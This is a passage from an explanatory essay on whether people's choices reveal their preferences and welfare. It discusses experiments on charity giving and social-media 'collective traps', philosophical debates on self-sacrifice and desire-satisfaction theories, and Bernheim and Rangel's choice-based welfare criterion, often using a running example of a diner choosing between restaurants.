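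The formula doesn't account for everyone. It implies that anyone who gives more than $1 would be better off leaving, but 26 of the 61 people in the two ordinary games decided to give something and stayed. In the private game, 13 of 24 gave money to someone who wasn't expecting any. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) used a similar condition, in which recipients didn't know they were in an experiment. People who give in such conditions can't be trying to meet the recipient's expectations. They may care about the other person or want to think of themselves as generous.

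Of the 43 people in the ordinary games who had decided to give something, 17 took the gift back by leaving. Plausibly, these 17 had wanted to keep the money all along and decided to give only because of the stranger's expectations. We can't conclude that expectations explain giving in general. The average gift was $2.67 in the second ordinary game and $1.79 in the private one, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small.

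Suppose the diner gets a similar offer and can pay a little, before the friends call, to have the phone disconnected for the evening. Some diners might pay, even though they would have joined the friends if the call had come. Their two choices are consistent if the total states include the invitation. These diners rank an Italian meal with no invitation above a Mexican meal with the friends, and both above an Italian meal after refusing.

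### When the collector gives notice

A charity collector at the door puts people in much the same position. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent collectors to 7,668 households in towns around Chicago in 2008 to ask for money for either a local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick to decline it. With warning, people who enjoy giving should try to be at home, while those who give only because they hate saying no should try to be out.

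About 41 per cent of households answered the door when they had no warning. The plain flyer reduced that share by roughly a tenth, and the flyer with the box reduced it by roughly a quarter, counting the households that ticked the box. The plain flyer had no clear effect on how many households gave. The flyer with the box reduced giving by an estimated 28 per cent for the hospital and 40 per cent for the research centre, almost entirely because fewer households gave $10 or less.

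The evidence that people avoided the collectors is stronger than the evidence that they gave less. For the hospital, the raw share of households that gave was higher with the box (7.9 per cent) than with no flyer (6.8 per cent). The estimated fall appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between collectors, days and places. The adjustment is reasonable because they did not use every kind of flyer in every period, but the fall is statistically significant only when they combine the two charities.

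DellaVigna and colleagues consider other reasons why people might avoid a collector. If the flyer made the charity look bad, large gifts should have fallen as well as small ones, but only small gifts fell. If people wanted to give but disliked talking to collectors, they could have given by post or online, but only one household in the study did.

To estimate how many donors gave unwillingly, the researchers built a model in which refusing a collector in person has a cost. The cost is highest for giving nothing and falls steadily to zero as the gift approaches a socially acceptable amount. To measure how readily people change their plans to be at home, they offered thousands of other households up to $10 to answer a survey. They estimated the cost of giving nothing at about $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. By these estimates, half the donors would have preferred to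 avoid the collector, and most gave more than they would have liked.

The model may be wrong to assume that a household's wish to help a charity is the same whether or not a collector is at the door. Someone who hears about sick children from a collector may, for a few minutes, really want to help. They may then avoid the next collector as a dieter avoids a bakery, because they know what they will want once they are there. The flyers show that many people would rather not be in that situation, but not whether the collector changes what they want or overrides it.

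The results also apply only to door-to-door giving. DellaVigna and colleagues point out that people who refuse a doorstep collector, or give only under pressure, probably support other charities, perhaps for different reasons.

### Leaving alone or leaving together

In the examples so far, people changed their choices because of what others ordered, said or expected. Other people can also affect a choice because a product is worth more, or being without it feels worse, when everyone else has it. Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth studied this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), which the *American Economic Review* published in 2025.

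The researchers asked American college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, about giving up the platform for four weeks in three situations. In the first, everyone else kept using it. In the second, the researchers had offered to pay all the other participating students at the university to stop. In the third, all the participating students, including the person answering, would stop together. The researchers told the students that their answers could determine real offers, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

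| Average value of four weeks without the platform | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Stopping when peers had offers to stop too | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone stopping together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid something for everyone to stop using the app together. The result was weaker for Instagram, where 46 per cent would have paid and the median user wanted about $10 in compensation.

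Many of these students have a ranking like the commenter's list of three evenings. Their first choice is for nobody to use the platform, their second is to use it along with everyone else, and their last is to be the only one without it. If we observed only that they use TikTok, we might wrongly infer that they are glad it exists.

It would also be a mistake to infer that they secretly prefer not to use it. Suppose we set the value of nobody using TikTok at 0 and treat peers who have been offered money to stop as if they had stopped. The average answers then imply roughly these values, in dollars:

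| | Peers use TikTok | Peers don't use TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −24 | 39 |
| Student doesn't | −79 | 0 |

The average student would rather be on TikTok whatever their peers do, but would also rather their peers were not on it. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. A student can have a narrow preference for using TikTok and still wish that everyone would stop.

Some students' preferences do depend on their peers, though the averages don't show it. Ninety-two per cent of TikTok users wanted payment to stop using it alone, but only 72 per cent did if their peers had offers to stop too. For Instagram, the figures are 86 and 69 per cent. So for about a fifth of users, the preference for being on or off the platform seems to depend on who else is there.

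*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports why people stay on a platform they would like everyone to leave. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent of the Instagram users and 40 per cent of the TikTok users. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. Addiction differs from fear of missing out because an addicted student might struggle to stop even if all their friends had.

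A general dislike of technology companies doesn't seem to explain the results. The researchers put the same questions to 272 users of map apps, who on average wanted to be paid to accept everyone losing access. Only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without such apps.

There are two larger reasons for caution. First, only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may value the platforms more. Second, the students never stopped using the platforms together. The researchers had said they would arrange this only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never did. Students in the later experiments put the researchers' chance of success at about 45 per cent, so they did not treat the question as purely hypothetical, but they were still describing a situation none of them had experienced.

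The answers also depend on how much of the world changes. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid to have all participants at their university stop using the app for four weeks, but only 33 per cent said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Both answers can be sincere, because a month's break with your classmates is a different total state from a world in which nobody has the app.

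In a follow-up study, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues had groups of peers cut down on TikTok and Instagram together. These people spent more time on other social apps than people in earlier experiments who had given up a platform on their own. Friends who leave TikTok together can meet on another app, an option that someone leaving by themselves doesn't have. Similarly, the diner's solo dinners may tell us little about where they would want to go if all the friends were willing to change their plans.

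## Which ranking shows what is good for the chooser?

Economists use choices to judge how well off people are, as well as to predict what they will do. If commuters take a new bus when they could have driven, an economist may conclude that the bus has made them better off. But Samuelson warned that nothing in the 1938 paper bore on welfare economics, except by revealing that it had been confused with the study of choice (quoted in Edelman 2021, *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*).

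There are good reasons to use choices anyway. Edelman points out that they are detailed, that they cover every area of life, and that people make them even when they can't explain what they want. An economist who ignores choices also risks telling other people how to live.

In "Rational Fools", Sen observed that saying someone prefers x may mean that they are better off with x or that they choose x. If we use "prefer" in both senses at once, we seem to show, without any evidence, that people always choose what is best for them. Hausman denies that preferring something means being better off with it. His example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win back the US Senate but rightly believes that this will not affect her own interests. She might even think that she would do better under the Democrats.

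The diner's total ranking also reflects more than the diner's own good. It puts the Mexican evening with friends first, perhaps because the diner enjoys their company, wants them to have the dinner they like, feels bound by a promise or fears what they will say.

### A father's life insurance

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, used this to argue against a theory of welfare that the philosopher Richard Brandt had defended. On that theory, what is best for you is whatever you would most want, all things considered, if you had full information.

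*Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) retells Overvold's main example. A father wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons go to college and live happily. Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, with some guilt he would have got over, and that he knew all this when he chose.

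The father plainly sacrificed himself. But he acted voluntarily, so he did what he most wanted, and he knew what he was giving up. The theory therefore implies that dying was best for him and that he sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to everyone who knowingly gives something up for others, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible by definition. Brandt eventually accepted this criticism.

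Overvold uses "want" to cover every motive, including duty, in reply to the objection that the father acted from duty and did not want to die. Hausman's total evaluations are just as broad, so Overvold's argument applies to them too if we treat them as a measure of welfare. If we use "want" more narrowly, self-sacrifice is possible again, but then people don't always choose what they most want.

Some generous acts are not sacrifices. Heathwood considers a donor who would feel so guilty about keeping the money that giving it away leaves them better off. Similarly, a diner who would feel miserable eating ravioli alone may lose nothing by joining their friends.

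### Preferences about one's own life

The usual reply to Overvold's argument is to count only some of a person's preferences. Overvold proposed counting those for outcomes that logically require the person to exist at the time. The diner can't eat with friends without existing, so the wish for company counts. The friends could eat Mexican food even if the diner didn't exist, so the wish to give them their favourite dinner doesn't count.

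The father's sons could go to college without him, so his strongest wish no longer counts, and his death can be a sacrifice. But the rule excludes too much for Heathwood, who thinks that if you longed for your team to win and it did, the evening went well for you in at least one respect. The rule also includes too much. Barrett (2025) notes in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that "I do my duty" requires me to exist, so the rule counts doing my duty as good for me even when it harms me greatly.

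In judging what is good for us, Barrett would count whatever we want for our own sake. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake, or for his own. The person, the outcome and the strength of the desire can be the same in both cases, so Barrett argues that a desire also has a target, which is whoever the person wants the thing for. Close relationships can affect what is good for us on this test, since we often want things to go well for a partner or child partly for our own sake. A diner who wants to be considerate as a personal project would also benefit from going along with the friends.

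We can apply the test to table one, where Italian food is worth 3 points, Mexican food 2 and company 5. Suppose the diner wants the food for the diner's own sake, and *s* of the 5 points for company come from wanting it for the same reason. The rest come from wanting it for the friends' sake or out of duty. The Mexican evening is then worth 2 + *s* to the diner and the Italian evening 3, so going along is better for the diner only if *s* is more than 1. But the total values are still 7 for the Mexican evening and 3 for the Italian one, so the diner goes along whatever *s* is.

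Counting only the taste in food gives the wrong answer for a diner who loves the friends' company, because it sets *s* to 0 and always ranks the Italian evening higher. If all 5 points are for the pleasure of being with them, the Mexican evening is worth 7 to the diner, but an economist who went by taste would recommend eating Italian food alone, which is worth 3. The narrow ranking of cuisines is therefore no better than the total ranking as a general measure of welfare.

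We would learn more from the friends' text saying that they don't mind who comes. If it removed both the duty and the wish to please them, the diner would join them only when *s* is above 1. But a diner may not know how much of their wish for company is for their own sake. Barrett thinks a desire's target is probably a basic psychological fact, which we can't define in other terms. That may be true, but it doesn't help an economist much in measuring the target.

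### Adding up satisfied desires

Heathwood answers Overvold without leaving out any desires. He ranks lives by how far the person would get what they want during each one, rather than by which whole life they prefer. The best life has the greatest balance of satisfied over frustrated desires, weighted by strength. The father's longer life could contain decades of satisfied desires, so it could be better for him even though he preferred to die. In that case, his death was a sacrifice.

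People change their minds about which life they would like to have led. If that preference determined how good a life is overall, the same life could be good on Monday and bad on Tuesday. This approach also avoids that problem, because the balance of satisfied desires across the whole life doesn't change in this way.

Heathwood applies the theory to Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday but works at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. Whether she gave anything up depends on what she would have wanted while at the disco. If she would soon have been absorbed in the music, she probably had a worse night at the soup kitchen. But if she would have spent the evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is not obvious that she lost anything.

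We can use the same question to decide whether the polite diner made a sacrifice by going along with their friends. If they would soon have forgotten about the friends while eating pasta instead, it was a sacrifice. If they would have kept wishing they had gone along, it wasn't, even if they went only out of duty. We can't tell which from any choice between the two evenings, because the answer depends on what the diner would have wanted at the other restaurant.

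The theory also implies that the nervous person in the tea cups may be wrong about what is good for them. If they would have loved the roller coaster, riding it could have been better for them even though they preferred not to. But Psy-Kosh compared such a change of taste to an addictive drug. An addict with a reliable supply has many strong desires that are promptly satisfied, so the simple version of the theory implies that the addict has a good life unless something else in it goes badly. Heathwood acknowledges that the theory may need refining.

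*Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* moves further from choice and ties the value of an event to the total gratification it brings a well-informed person. One reason is that an event hardly seems worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it happens. Overvold had considered and rejected measuring self-interest by pleasure, arguing that knowledge and achievement can also make a life go better. On either view, an economist can't tell what is good for people from their choices alone.

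### Splitting the bill

Even if people care only about themselves and know all the facts, their choices may not show that they are doing well. Suppose the diner and one friend agree to split the bill equally. Pasta costs £10 and is worth £24 to each of them, while steak costs £30 and is worth £36. Someone paying for their own meal would order pasta, because it leaves them £14 better off and steak only £6.

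When they split the bill, each pays only half the extra cost of their own steak. If one orders steak and the other pasta, the bill is £40 and each pays £20. The table shows what each person's meal is worth to them minus what they pay, with the diner's figure first.

| | Friend orders pasta | Friend orders steak |
|---|---|---|
| Diner orders pasta | £14, £14 | £4, £16 |
| Diner orders steak | £16, £4 | £6, £6 |

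The diner does better with steak whatever the friend orders, getting £16 rather than £14 if the friend orders pasta and £6 rather than £4 if the friend orders steak. The same is true for the friend. They both order steak and end up with £6 each, when they could have had £14 each by both ordering pasta.

The diner's order shows a preference for both people having steak over the diner having pasta while the friend has steak. It doesn't show a preference for both having steak over both having pasta, because neither of them can bring about two pastas alone. An economist who inferred from the empty plates that the two were happy with the arrangement would be wrong. The same inference would be wrong about the students who used TikTok but would have paid for everyone to stop.

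Choices can still show what the diners prefer. We could watch what each of them orders when eating alone, or ask the diner to choose between two pastas and two steaks for the table, and either test would show that they prefer the pastas. But it is a mistake to treat a choice made in response to what others are doing as a preference for everything that results.

Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* discusses Tom Slee's book about such cases, *No One Makes You Shop at Wal-Mart* (2006). In one of Slee's examples, you fall down a well and your friend offers to throw you a rope for $1,000,000. You pay, which shows that you prefer paying to dying, but you would rather have had the rope for free. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote a hostile review of the book, and Stafford takes the main criticism to be that Slee neglects what economists know about avoiding bad outcomes in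 markets. For example, the two friends at the restaurant could ask for separate bills. That would solve their problem, but someone first has to notice that they have one, and no one can tell that from their orders alone.

Edelman suggests counting only choices that express a person's values, and describes interviews to identify them. For example, Janet takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. If she was looking for any job that paid, her choice reflects her situation more than her values. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, and considered several, it may express something she cares about. Counting only choices that express values could exclude some made under pressure, but not self-sacrifice, since the father in Overvold's example may have been acting on the value he cared about most.

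### Better in every relevant setting

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, argue that an economist should follow people's choices where those choices agree, and accept that there is no answer where they conflict. They don't try to find a true preference behind the choices.

They describe each choice by its menu and its *ancillary condition*, a feature of the setting that may affect what people choose but that the economist doesn't count when judging the result. Examples are the order of a list, the time of the decision, and which option people get if they do nothing. The economist also decides which settings are relevant to welfare. Option x is then better than option y if the person never chooses y in a relevant setting where x is available.

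This relation can't be circular. Suppose a were better than b, b better than c, and c better than a. A person offered all three could choose none of them, because each is worse than another option on the menu. But Bernheim and Rangel assume that people choose something from every menu, and that the relevant settings include every finite menu.

The rule may leave two options unranked. In one of their examples, a person chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. By the rule, a is better than b and b is better than c, but neither a nor c is better than the other, because the person has chosen each when the other was available.

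The result for the diner depends on which features count as part of an option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, so colour belongs to the option, while the time or manner of choosing belongs to the setting. By this test, company is part of the option, since the diner would have the same companions whoever booked the table.

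| What we compare | What the diner of table one chooses | Which is better |
|---|---|---|
| Italian and Mexican food | Italian when alone, Mexican when the friends insist on it | Neither |
| Italian with friends and Mexican with friends | Italian every time | Italian with friends |
| Mexican with friends and Italian alone | Mexican every time | Mexican with friends |

This diner likes Italian better in any company, but there is still no answer about food as such. To get one, we would have to count only the nights when the choice of food doesn't affect the company. For whole evenings, the answers match the diner's total ranking.

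The rule also doesn't rank Italian against Mexican if the diner votes for Italian in a secret ballot and for Mexican by a show of hands. An economist could exclude the show of hands, perhaps because people who choose in front of others often regret it, but regret is evidence other than the choices themselves. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to exclude settings like this, but want them to state their reasons openly.

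The rule works less well for the polite diner. This diner also chooses Mexican with friends over Italian alone every time, so the rule ranks the Mexican evening as better for them, even if they go purely out of duty. If the father would always choose to die for his sons' education, the rule also ranks his death as better for him. Bernheim and Rangel designed the rule never to overrule a choice made in a relevant setting, but we might want to overrule choices that are consistently self-sacrificing.

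Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky's *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (2024) addresses a closely related problem, using an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing, so she always splits it equally, but she fervently wishes that someone else would give her all of it. Asking her to choose between dividing the money herself and letting someone else give it all to her wouldn't reveal this wish, because she would feel responsible for that choice too.

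The difficulty is general. Let U(X, x) be the value to a person of choosing x from menu X. Adding an amount W(X) that depends only on the menu raises or lowers every option on that menu equally, so the person makes the same choices. We therefore can't infer from these choices whether they are better off with one menu than with another. If the friends' phone call makes the diner's evening worse by 10 points whatever the diner then does, the diner will still choose Mexican, at −3 against −7 for the alternative, and we can't learn from that choice that they would rather the phone hadn't rung.

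To get round this, Bernheim and colleagues asked people in an online experiment what feelings they expected from different ways of dividing money with a partner. They used people's choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them, then compared the same division when the person chose it and when a computer did. People were better off with any given division if the computer chose it without revealing the alternative, especially when the division was less equal. Their own choices therefore overstated how much better an equal division was for them, and could even favour it when an unequal one was better for them.

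The results also cast doubt on measuring how much a request harms people by the price they will pay to avoid it, as some researchers have done with charity collectors. In the experiment, having a choice between staying to divide the money and leaving made each option less attractive than it would have been alone. In this setting, the price typically understated what people gained from a chance to share.

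This method can show that Norma would be happier if someone else decided, but it relies on people to predict their feelings and counts only those feelings. A diner who keeps a promise out of commitment, and would feel no guilt or pride either way, would make the same choice as one who dreads feeling guilty. Someone using the method might then attribute the first diner's choice to a feeling that happened to accompany it, such as pleasure in the company, and conclude that the evening was better for that diner than it was.
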